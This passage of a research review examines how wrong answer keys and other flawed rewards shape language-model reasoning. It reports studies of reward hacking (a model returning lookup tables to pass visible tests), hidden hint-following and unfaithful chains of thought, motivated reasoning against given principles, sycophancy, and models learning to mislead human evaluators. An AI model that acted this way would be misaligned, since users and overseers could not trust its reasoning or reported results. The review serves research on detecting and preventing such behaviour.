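The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Shao and colleagues found a gap of 5 points between wrong and correct labels on MATH-500, and Zhu and Kang found a larger gap of 9 points. In both studies, the model trained on wrong labels still did somewhat better than the untrained model when it had one attempt per problem. Zhu and Kang show that this gain is no larger than the gain from learning the answer format, so the wrong labels need not have taught any mathematics. With several attempts per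 problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one. It had become more consistent but could solve a narrower range of problems.

During training, the model earned 149% more reward on wrong labels than on correct ones, largely because of how Shao and colleagues chose the labels. Each wrong label was the answer the model already gave most often, so it was easy to match from the start. The model's outputs also became less varied than under correct labels. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the reward reinforces the answers the model already favours and gives it little incentive to try others.

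After training on partly or wholly wrong labels, the model's responses to test problems were also 5.2% to 23.9% shorter, averaged over the benchmarks, than after training on correct labels. The drop was largest on AIME problems, where the average response fell from 1,343 tokens to 932 when every label was wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tried labels that had nothing to do with the problem, such as random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though they stopped the training early. A wrong label should have no effect if the model never produces it, but a model that answers thousands of problems will sometimes match a random number by chance. In a group of 16 rollouts, if only one matches the label, it gets an advantage of about +3.87, and training makes any correct answers in the group less likely. The other problems would outweigh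 these chance matches in a mostly correct dataset, but when every label is random, the matches supply nearly all the training signal, which is probably why the model deteriorated.

### Human errors in database queries

The errors in these mathematics experiments are artificial. To test the effect of real errors, Zhu and Kang used their 600 examples from BIRD, 62% of which had needed correction. In each example, a model must turn an English question into a database query. They trained each of five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. The reward depended on whether the model's query returned the same result as the stored query. They tested the models on a separate set of questions whose answers other people had checked and corrected.

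All five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is the best evidence that ordinary human mistakes in an answer key do harm, even to large models. However, the corrected set not only has no wrong labels but also has more correct ones, 600 instead of 228. A model trained on the original set could do worse because it learned bad habits from the wrong labels, or only because it had fewer correct examples to learn from. Training on the 228 correctly labeled examples alone would help separate these effects.

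The same problem affects any comparison that holds dataset size fixed, because a wrong label takes the place of a useful one even if the model never gives that wrong answer.

### Qwen tolerates more corruption than Llama

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, varied the share of wrong labels from none to nearly all. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. The mathematics and science training sets each had 2,048 problems. To corrupt a label, they sampled 96 responses from the model and used the most frequent wrong answer in its place.

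When up to 30% of labels were wrong, test accuracy in most settings stayed close to that of a run with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% of labels wrong. Llama models deteriorated in those subjects once half of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on the graph puzzles.

During training, Qwen earned less reward as the share of wrong labels grew, as one would expect if it was learning methods that lead to right answers. Llama's reward on mathematics barely changed, so it fitted wrong labels about as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as memorization. This is plausible because a run of 496 updates with 64 problems each goes through the 2,048 problems about 15 times. If Llama had instead learned wrong rules, the mixture of right and wrong labels should have been hard to fit.

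### What their faithfulness scores measured

Rahman and colleagues trace the difference between the models to what they call reasoning faithfulness, but their evidence linking low faithfulness to poor tolerance of wrong labels is indirect. They measured faithfulness mainly in models trained on eight correctly labeled examples, and they report no separate score for models trained on corrupted labels. In the eight-example runs, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and more of its correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them. The kinds of model that scored badly on faithfulness in these runs also tolerated wrong labels poorly in other runs.

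Their definition is also narrower than the name suggests. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, regardless of whether the answer was right. A response that derives 24 and then abruptly answers 48 would get the lowest score. A response that argues smoothly for the parallelogram and reaches 48 could get the highest. The score therefore detects answers that the reasoning doesn't support, but a good rationalization would pass. There is also little evidence that the judge was reliable. Two other models agreed with it fairly well, but on only 16 responses, and people did a small additional check.

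Rahman and colleagues then tested whether they could raise the faithfulness score before reinforcement learning began. They took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and trained it to imitate solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems. The solutions included long, explicit reasoning in one version of the training and only the final write-up in another. Before this step, they trained some of the models on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on explicit reasoning raised the score, and the models that had also been trained on the extra text scored highest.

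The extra reading also helped when labels were wrong, especially in combination with explicit reasoning. In the runs with 70% of labels wrong, explicit reasoning produced the best results with the extra reading but no meaningful improvement on test problems without it. The extra reading followed by final write-ups alone gave modest gains. Knowledge of mathematics therefore seems to matter at least as much as practice in writing out reasoning, perhaps because a model that knows the subject can learn more from the remaining correct labels.

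### Why moderate noise looks harmless in some studies

Zhu and Kang say that no level of noise is safe, while Rahman and colleagues found little harm at 30%. Gupta and Joshi resolve many such disagreements by distinguishing random reward errors from labels that repeat a model's own mistakes. They cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and 75.9% with no flips. A flipped question rewards every wrong answer, so it favors no particular error, whereas a wrong label rewards the same error each time it appears, and the model can settle on it. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped.

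That distinction doesn't separate Zhu and Kang from Rahman and colleagues, because both teams used the models' own errors as labels. Their results are partly compatible, though. With 10% of labels wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, which another team could reasonably describe as close to the clean run. Rahman and colleagues' statement that Qwen maintained its gains at 70% means that it still improved, though it may not have matched a model trained on correct labels.

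The choice of problems probably explains some of the rest. Zhu and Kang mislabeled only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the model initially gave the label more often than the right answer. Rahman and colleagues kept problems that the model had solved between one and 15 times out of 16, spread evenly over that range. On about half of them, the right answer was at least as common as all the wrong ones together. Yang and colleagues' theorem about early training assumes this kind of head start for the right answer, which Rahman and colleagues' problems often have and Zhu and Kang's mislabeled problems lack by design.

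The length of training and the learning rate may also matter. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times as high. Their model trained entirely on wrong labels peaked around step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. Shao and colleagues reported their results after 300 steps. If damage from wrong labels accumulates late, a run that is shorter or uses a lower learning rate will not show all of it.

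Some of the labels that Rahman and colleagues treated as wrong may also have been correct. They counted an answer as wrong if their checking program rejected it, which is how correct answers had ended up in the earlier dataset. If 16.4% of their wrong labels were also correct, a nominal 70% of wrong labels would be about 59%. The true correction is probably smaller, because Shao and colleagues had selected problems on which the model and the key disagreed, and faulty keys are especially common among those.

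These results suggest that a small share of wrong labels reduces accuracy slightly for a model that knows the subject well and more for a model that doesn't. However, both mathematics studies spread the wrong labels across many kinds of problem, so neither tested an answer key that is wrong on every problem of one kind, such as those about triangles.

### What accuracy can't reveal about rationalization

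These experiments give good evidence, most clearly in Llama's rewards, that RLVR can teach a model wrong answers to its training problems. They give much weaker evidence about the reasoning that leads to those answers, mainly because of how the researchers chose the labels.

Suppose a model forgets to halve in 40 of its 64 attempts at the triangle problem and answers 48. Shao and colleagues' method would make 48 the label. The model already has a derivation of 48, so it has nothing to rationalize, and the reward makes it more confident in an honest mistake. Zhu and Kang's loop of confirmation describes this well without assuming that the model is trying to justify an expected answer.

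A label creates pressure to rationalize only if it conflicts with what the model would otherwise conclude. Some of Rahman and colleagues' labels did, because the model usually solved those problems correctly. But the models were small and made many errors, so most of their rewarded wrong answers would still have been ordinary errors rather than rationalizations. Random numbers conflict with nearly every derivation but follow no pattern a model could learn. The human errors in BIRD are the most realistic, and the models trained on them were the largest, so those models are the most likely to have overridden a correct result. Zhu and Kang reported accuracy for those runs but did not analyze the reasoning.

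In Rahman and colleagues' study, a model did override its own reasoning, but in runs that rewarded agreement among its own answers rather than a match with a stored label. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer, as it did on other problems. The printed excerpt includes no justification for the 0.

The shorter responses in Zhu and Kang's experiment are weak evidence against rationalization. A model that had learned to derive 24 and then justify 48 should write longer responses. But an excuse can be as short as one sentence about a parallelogram, and a model that stops checking its work might save more words than the excuse adds. A simpler explanation for the drop is that wrong answers may often come from skipped steps, so rewarding them favours short solutions. The researchers also measured length on test problems,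 where there was no wrong label to justify. A better way to look for excuses is to examine rollouts on the mislabeled training problems that mention the right answer before giving the wrong one.

Test accuracy has the same limitation. A model could learn to argue for whatever answer a grader seems to expect and still do well on MATH-500, because those questions contain no hints toward a wrong answer. So Qwen's tolerance of 70% wrong labels isn't evidence that its reasoning stayed honest.

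## Experiments where the wrong answer can be predicted

A model can argue for an expected answer only if it can predict what that answer is. In the experiments with corrupted answer keys, the model mostly couldn't do this without memorizing the key. Other experiments make the expected answer easy to predict, by putting it in the prompt or by rewarding the same kind of choice every time. They are further from ordinary RLVR, in which the prompt contains only the problem, but they show what happens to a model's reasoning when something other than the evidence favours one answer.

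### Giving a model the wrong answer

In the usual test, a model answers the same question twice, once with a hint at one of the answers and once without. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a reader can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this comparison and found that models justified biased answers with convincing reasoning that left out the bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested newer models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced them, according to *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026).

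Models vary a lot in how often they admit to using a hint. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave two open models hinted questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

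Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer most often when the conversation made it look as if they had already given that answer and the user asked them to explain it. They switched least often on algebra problems and most often on commonsense questions, where several answers can be plausible. It should therefore be hard for a model to rationalize a wrong answer for the area of a triangle with a base of 8 and a height of 6.

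In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) show what a model writes when it is asked to reach a given wrong answer to a mathematics problem. They wanted realistic student errors for testing tutoring software, so they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem and a student's wrong answer, and asked for the work of a confident seventh-grader whose one mistake leads to that answer. The model could also reply that no plausible mistake would produce it.

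In one problem, about a saleswoman's stock of vacuum cleaners, the right answer was 18 and the student's was 36. The model worked backwards to 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18, wrote that this wasn't right, and replaced it with 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36, which is the same calculation in a different order and still equals 18. In another problem, the model correctly solved for 10 spoons and then subtracted 6 to reach the student's answer of 4, although 6 appears nowhere in the problem. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". A model that had derived 24 for the triangle and needed to answer 48 would have to do something similar.

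The pattern was common but not typical. A judge model scored all 26,584 solutions for realism and gave 23.8% the lowest score, which covers correct-then-fudge as well as incoherent arithmetic and other implausible work. It gave 67.3% the highest score, so the model writing the solutions usually found an ordinary mistake that led to the wrong answer. The judge also missed some fudges. One solution that passed every filter calculates a speed of 90 miles per hour, then answers 60 because the driver had already been going at 60. The prompt contained both the correct and the wrong answer, so the model may not have needed to derive the correct one. The experiment shows that a model can fake a derivation on request, but it doesn't show that the model tends to do so.

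Ikram and colleagues also gave models the beginning of a student's flawed solution and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6, which had not been trained toward a wrong answer, still ended with the right answer 70.4% of the time and with the student's answer only 21.6% of the time. A reward for wrong answers would have to overcome this tendency to reach the right answer despite instructions.

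### A training method built on justifying the key

One early method for teaching models to reason used such justifications on purpose. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and repeated four steps:

1. The model attempts every problem, and the program keeps the reasoning that ends in the stored answer.
2. For each problem the model got wrong, the program shows it the stored answer and asks for reasoning that leads there.
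3. The program deletes the hint from the prompt, so that the model appears to have reasoned unaided.
4. The original model trains on both sets of reasoning, and the result becomes the model for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the second step "rationalization", without implying dishonesty. It sped up learning on addition problems, where the model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds. A version trained on answers without reasoning reached 76.3%.

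Showing the model the listed answer and asking for an argument is like letting a student look up the answer and work out how to get there, but when the label is wrong, the model has to justify a wrong answer. If the key wrongly lists 48 for the triangle problem, a model that correctly answers 24 is marked wrong. The program then shows it 48 and asks for an argument, and the model trains on that argument as if it had reached 48 without being shown it.

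Ordinary RLVR has some protection against this, because a wrong label has no effect until the model produces the wrong answer on its own. STaR's second step removes that protection. It also selects for bad labels as the model improves, since a competent model fails mostly on problems that are very hard or mislabeled. This follows from the procedure. Zelikman and colleagues did not measure it, though they note that CommonsenseQA, one of their datasets, contains many typos and ambiguous questions.

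### Favouring an answer without a hint

A model that rationalizes an answer without a hint must have acquired a bias toward that answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes justify answers that come from such biases. They asked 15 models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A, and looked for models that kept giving the same answer to both.

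Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, said no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Other models changed the facts, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

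The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched its general leaning toward yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 13.49% of 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. The base model Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to please users, was inconsistent on 3.25%.

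A change of wording may simply lead a model to recall different facts and reason honestly from them to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this explanation less likely because the changes are systematic, and because they could partly predict the leaning from the models' internal activity before any reasoning began. If they are right, a model can argue for a favoured answer without an instruction or a visible hint. An update that makes the answer 48 more likely could have the same effect as a built-in leaning toward "no".

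### Rewarding a model for using a hint

The experiments so far used models without training them further. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. The labels were all correct and the guess was right 75% of the time, so a model that always copied the professor would earn the reward that often.

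With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy levelled off at about that figure. It followed wrong guesses far more often than before training, yet its chain of thought seldom contained the guessed number. The researchers altered the number, either in the prompt or in the chain of thought, and measured which change moved the final answer more. As training went on, changing the prompt had more effect on the answer and changing the chain of thought had less.

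The model had clearly learned to take its answer from the prompt, and its reasoning was unfaithful, but it is less clear that the model was rationalizing. A chain of thought that never states the hinted number can hardly be an argument for it. The behavior is closer to writing some routine arithmetic, like the text left over from earlier rewards, and then giving a different answer.

Other small models have learned to copy hints in the same way. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems with a leaked answer in the prompt. The model copied the leaked answer and failed when the researchers removed or replaced that answer. Singhal and Kumar's model also depended on hints, but it did write plausible reasoning for the hinted answers.

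Jia and colleagues found a more elaborate version in programming. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model faulty code and the tests it had to pass. The model could repair the code or return a table of the expected outputs for each test. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones, and the tables became more common. With ordinary training, the model almost never wrote the table in its chain of thought before submitting it. The check searched for lookup code, so it could have missed a vaguer mention of the table, but someone reading the reasoning would usually have had little warning.

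### Hints after ordinary training

In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems with no hints or intended loopholes. At intervals during training, they tested it on 1,000 other problems with wrong hints added. The training did not make the model resistant to hints. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that mentioned it fell as training continued.

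This matters for mislabeled data because the reward had never favoured following hints. Outcome rewards seem to have made the model's existing tendency to follow hints harder to detect, perhaps only because the reward never depended on mentioning them. After a change to the training update, the model kept mentioning the hints but still followed them. However, this result comes from one model and one dataset, and other evidence suggests the opposite.

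*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that RLVR sometimes makes a chain of thought more informative about what the model is doing, especially early in training. This effect depends heavily on the data, and varied problems and instruction-following tasks are critical to it. The paper attributes the gains mainly to less varied responses and closer attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A model that attends more closely to the prompt could become better at reporting a hint without becoming less likely to use it.

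Yu and colleagues found a similar split across their 40 kinds of task. On 17 of them, another model had more trouble recovering the answer from the reasoning after training. But on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, the reasoning became more informative and more important to the answer. A plausible explanation is that the model could not do those tasks without working through them, so rewarding the right answer also favoured reasoning that led to it. A model with a reliable shortcut, such as a leaked answer, can earn the reward without such reasoning.

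### Training a preference and then asking for the opposite

Howe and Carroll did not use hints. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer one kind of answer and then instructed it to give the other kind. One set of questions offered a choice between a reward now and a larger reward later, and another offered a choice between a safe option and a risky one. They trained a separate model to prefer each option, which made four tasks. In a fifth task, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests.

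For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, with its reasoning and answer in separate sections. On the four choice tasks, a program scored only the recommendation, as 1 or 0, and not the reasoning behind it. The researchers then updated the model to favour the best response over the worst. They went through the training questions ten times. This algorithm differs from GRPO, but it too can reinforce bad reasoning that leads to a rewarded answer.

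The tests used about 60 new questions per task. Each prompt now included a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to the trained preference, and told the model to reason through them. A model trained to recommend waiting, for instance, received principles in favour of acting now. Over the ten rounds, the models followed the constitution less and less on all five tasks, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated their reasoning on each task as increasingly motivated.

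Some of the reasoning was inventive. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism. Another was instructed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate reward and wrote, "I may not even need it in a year".

To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 responses on the same five-point scale. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, agreement was high even after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). The sample came from one round of one task, and the rater was not neutral, but the judge's scores at least reflected something a person could also see.

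The most serious objection is that, on the four choice tasks, the model had to state its answer before considering the principles, so anything it wrote afterwards was bound to look like a defence of that answer. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in one go and already knew it would have to take the constitution into account. This only partly answers the objection, because a model that has just chosen to wait will naturally continue with reasons to wait.

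Their better reply is a second set of tests, in which they told the models to follow the constitution rigorously and did not ask for an answer first. The models obeyed more often on average, but in most settings they still obeyed less as training progressed. Motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. The main experiment's prompt for harmful requests also did not ask for an answer first, and the same trend appeared there.

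The instruction to discuss each principle probably contributed too. A model that has learned to recommend waiting, but must discuss a principle that favours acting now, can follow the principle, admit disregarding it, or reinterpret it. Training had made the model less likely to follow the principle and had never given it a reason to admit disregarding it, so one would expect some reinterpretation. Without the instruction, the model might have recommended waiting without making an excuse.

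Training in both directions helps rule out the possibility that a model came to prefer safe options because they seemed sensible to it, since the same starting model also learned to defend risky ones. This is close to the test that Kunda's account suggests, with the same questions and different goals. It isn't quite that test, because it compares two separately trained models, each of which could have sincerely adopted the view that its training rewarded, just as a model can learn a wrong formula for area. However, the models misread the instructions in whatever direction suited the trained answer, which counts against sincerity.

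Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, report no error bars, and leave open whether other model families would behave the same way. They also found that reading this sort of reasoning can mislead a small monitoring model that would have caught the violation from the answer alone.

### Looking for the answer before the reasoning

All these studies use the model's written output to infer what determined its answer. Several teams in 2026 instead examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify a particular fact from those activations. If a probe can predict the final answer before the model has written any reasoning, the answer may already have been fixed.

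Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most.

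An early answer is not by itself a sign of bias, since a person who knows at once that a sentence is implausible can still explain why. A more informative experiment used questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed the models' activations toward the opposite answer while they wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions.

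The models then sometimes invented a premise that made the wrong answer follow. On one sports question, for example, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes they gave true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. On the triangle problem, the first fault would be deciding that the question means a parallelogram, and the second would be writing "the area is 24, so the answer is 48". Many steered responses had both faults, especially under strong steering, which seems to have damaged the models' reasoning in general.

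Cox and colleagues applied the push to every word of the response, including the final answer, so it may have acted on the answer directly. That could explain the unsupported conclusions, but it explains the invented premises less well. The invented premises suggest that a model with an internal leaning toward an answer will change the facts it states to fit that answer, even without being trained to. The effect may be weaker in models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. On the one such model they tested, the probes had some success and steering had little.

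Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes on hinted questions and excluded responses that openly mentioned the hint. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer from a different one. Their probes predicted these switches before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 65 to 82%. The researchers also compared probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought, at telling motivated responses from those that would have agreed with the hint anyway. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied at the end did better.

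In one case, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, about as often as chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it approached its answer, although it never mentioned the hint.

These probes may be detecting something simpler than a plan to rationalize, such as uncertainty. A model that is unsure about a question is more likely to switch, so a probe that detects uncertainty could also predict switching. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that they do not yet know which features their probes use or whether those features cause the behaviour. They could also often recover the hint from models that went on to ignore it, which shows that a model can register a hint without following it.

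*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared how early a probe could read the final answer from the model's activations with how early another model could find it in the text. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could identify the answer much earlier, and the models went on writing as if they were still deciding. On harder GPQA questions, the gap was much smaller, particularly for DeepSeek-R1. Moments of apparent doubt, such as backtracking, occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in the model's belief.

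A model should be most able to rationalize a wrong label when the problem is easy. A strong model probably knows the area of a triangle before it starts to write, so its answer depends little on the written reasoning, which can take almost any form. When the model has to work through a problem to solve it, a wrong answer is more likely to come from an error in the work.

None of these three teams trained a model on wrong labels, but their methods would suit the triangle problem. Suppose a trained model answers 48. If a probe finds 24 at the start and 48 only near the end, the model has overridden its own result. If the probe finds 48 from the start, the model has memorized the answer or learned to expect it, and any derivation that follows is suspect. If the probe finds neither number until the model omits the halving step, the wrong answer probably comes from that omission.

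### How hints and preferences differ from wrong labels

The training experiments differ from one another, and from ordinary mislabeled data, in what the model can see and in what earns the reward.

| Training | What could reveal the rewarded answer | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted arithmetic (Jia and colleagues) | A guess in the prompt, right 75% of the time | The true answer |
| Trained preferences (Howe and Carroll) | The type of option, which never changes | The preferred option, every time |
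| Ordinary RLVR with scattered wrong labels | Nothing, unless the model has memorized the problem | The label, wrong on a few problems |
| RLVR with a patterned error in the key | A topic, source or layout that goes with the error | The label, wrong wherever the pattern applies |

Being good at the task removes the incentive to copy the hint in the arithmetic experiment, but not the incentive to learn a predictable labeling error. A model that can solve 95% of the sums by itself would lose reward by copying a professor who is right only 75% of the time. But when a distinctive layout marks the mislabeled geometry problems, even a model that can solve all of them earns more reward by giving the wrong answers that match the labels.

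Howe and Carroll's experiment is the best evidence here that rewards that ignore the reasoning can turn it into a justification. But plain label errors would produce a weaker conflict. Their models were explicitly instructed to do the opposite of what they had learned, whereas for a model that has learned to answer 48, the only conflict is with its own knowledge of geometry. That knowledge may be a strong obstacle, given how often models didn't follow hints on algebra. Or it may disappear if the model learns the wrong formula, in which case the model would have no conflict to explain away.

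Howe and Carroll's training data also had a larger share of bad examples than real answer keys do. They rewarded the same preference on every training question, with no correct labels to counteract it, whereas the share of wrong labels in real answer keys is closer to 5% than to 100%. They ask whether a dataset with 5% problematic responses would cause the problem 5% of the time or not at all.

There is even less evidence that models learn a general habit of working out what answer is expected. The test questions in Howe and Carroll's study were new, but the preferred type of option was the same as in training. A model could therefore carry its behavior over to the new questions by choosing safe options, without working out what a grader would reward. The model that learned to copy the professor responded to a cue that changed from problem to problem. But the professor was usually right,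 so following the professor's guess was a reasonable policy for a weak model, and the training gave it no practice in defending answers it had grounds to reject.

A direct test would train a model on an answer key with a systematic error in geometry, then give it questions from another subject, such as chemistry, with a note about which answer the marking scheme accepts. The accepted answer would vary from note to note. If the model followed the notes more often than it did before training, and more often than a model trained on a correct key, and gave new arguments for each answer, then the wrong labels would have taught it to justify the expected answer even outside geometry.

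## From a wrong answer key to pleasing people and graders

A model that guesses at a faulty answer key and a model that agrees with a mistaken user seem to have the same fault, since both give the answer someone expects instead of the one the evidence supports. It is tempting to conclude that training a model into one habit will also produce the other. That conclusion can rest on any of three connections, which need different evidence:

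- **Shared mechanism:** the same features inside the model produce both behaviours.
- **Shared cause:** the same kind of training mistake, a reward for wrong answers, produces each behaviour.
- **Transfer:** training on mislabeled problems makes a model more sycophantic toward people.

Two problems can share a cause without one transferring to the other. A developer might train a model on a geometry answer key that contains errors, and later on ratings from people who like to hear that they are right. Each mistake could do damage without making the other worse.

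### Human approval as a noisy label

Chat models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. The rater's choice serves as the label, so the label is wrong whenever a rater prefers a false answer because it is agreeable or well argued.

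Suppose the student asks whether 48 is the right area for the triangle. One response congratulates the student, and the other explains that they forgot to halve the product. A rater who hasn't worked out the area may well prefer the congratulations.

The classic evidence that raters reward sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, on four kinds of writing task. In existing records of human preferences, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing a model's outputs to score higher with a preference model sometimes made them less truthful.

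How much harm such choices do depends on how they are distributed. A preference model typically gives each response a score and converts the difference between two scores into a prediction:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 40% of raters prefer the congratulations to the correction, a well-fitted preference model scores the congratulations 0.41 lower, and training discourages them. If 60% prefer the congratulations, the model scores them 0.41 higher, and training favours congratulating the student on every prompt of this kind, even though 40% of raters chose correctly.

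A minority of bad ratings can also do harm if the preference model can't distinguish correct users from mistaken ones. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and raters prefer agreement in 95% of those cases and in 40% of the cases where the user is wrong. Raters then prefer agreement in 84% of all comparisons. The preference model will learn to score agreement higher in general, including when the user is wrong and most raters preferred a correction.

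Errors of this kind are much easier for a model to predict than most errors in an answer key. The user's opinion is in the prompt, so a model can learn to agree with it on any subject. In ordinary RLVR, nothing in the prompt indicates that a particular problem has a wrong label.

### Learning to convince the rater

Unlike a program that compares final answers, a rater also reads the argument, and may be more likely to approve of 48 if the excuse before it is good. Approval can therefore reward persuasion directly.

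*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by training language models with RLHF on question answering and programming and having people evaluate the results. It concluded that the imperfect training reward had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

In a further experiment, they replaced that reward with one given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark the answers as "unsure".

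For question answering, the perfect reward was an outcome reward with correct labels. It made the model more accurate without making it more persuasive, which is some evidence that outcome rewards alone don't make models skilled at persuasion. Wrong labels might change this, because an excuse can help a model get from 24 to 48. But the excuse only has to make 48 a likely continuation of the model's own text, which is easier than convincing a person who knows geometry.

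There is therefore direct evidence of a shared cause, which is that rewarding wrong answers can make them more common, whether the mistake is in an answer key or in a rater's judgment. However, the two kinds of reward teach different skills, and a wrong answer key gives a model no practice in reading a user's opinion.

### Sycophancy before any reward

Approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy either. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of open models. Some checkpoints were base models, which have had only pretraining. Others came after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, or after preference optimization, which uses people's choices. The rest were the released versions.

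They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. In one, which they call capitulation, the model drops an answer when the user objects to it. Base models largely didn't do this, but every checkpoint with later training did. The range of training stages implies that these included checkpoints trained only to imitate example answers. If so, capitulation can begin before any reward for being agreeable. The example answers might teach it by showing an assistant politely giving way. Base models also get little training in holding a conversation, which may explain part of the difference.

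When the objection named another answer, such as "isn't it 48?" to a model that had answered 24, most of the models with later training gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. The comparison covers imitation and preference training, so it doesn't show what RLVR on answer keys would add.

Sycophancy may have several mechanisms as well as several origins. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The responses looked similar, and a classifier given only their text identified the mode correctly 57.8% of the time. The model's internal activity, however, separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. The modes also relied on different attention circuitry, the parts of the network that move information between words. Some of that separation may reflect differences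 between the situations, because the modes responded most strongly to different inputs. Even so, different forms of sycophancy may not share a mechanism, so it is risky to assume that guessing at an answer key shares one with sycophancy.

### Siding with the grader

A faulty answer key might teach a model to defer to its grader instead of its users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary training hides this tendency because a model that tries to be right and a model that tries to match the label both answer 24 when the label is 24. Their answers differ only when the label is 48 and the model has some way to anticipate it.

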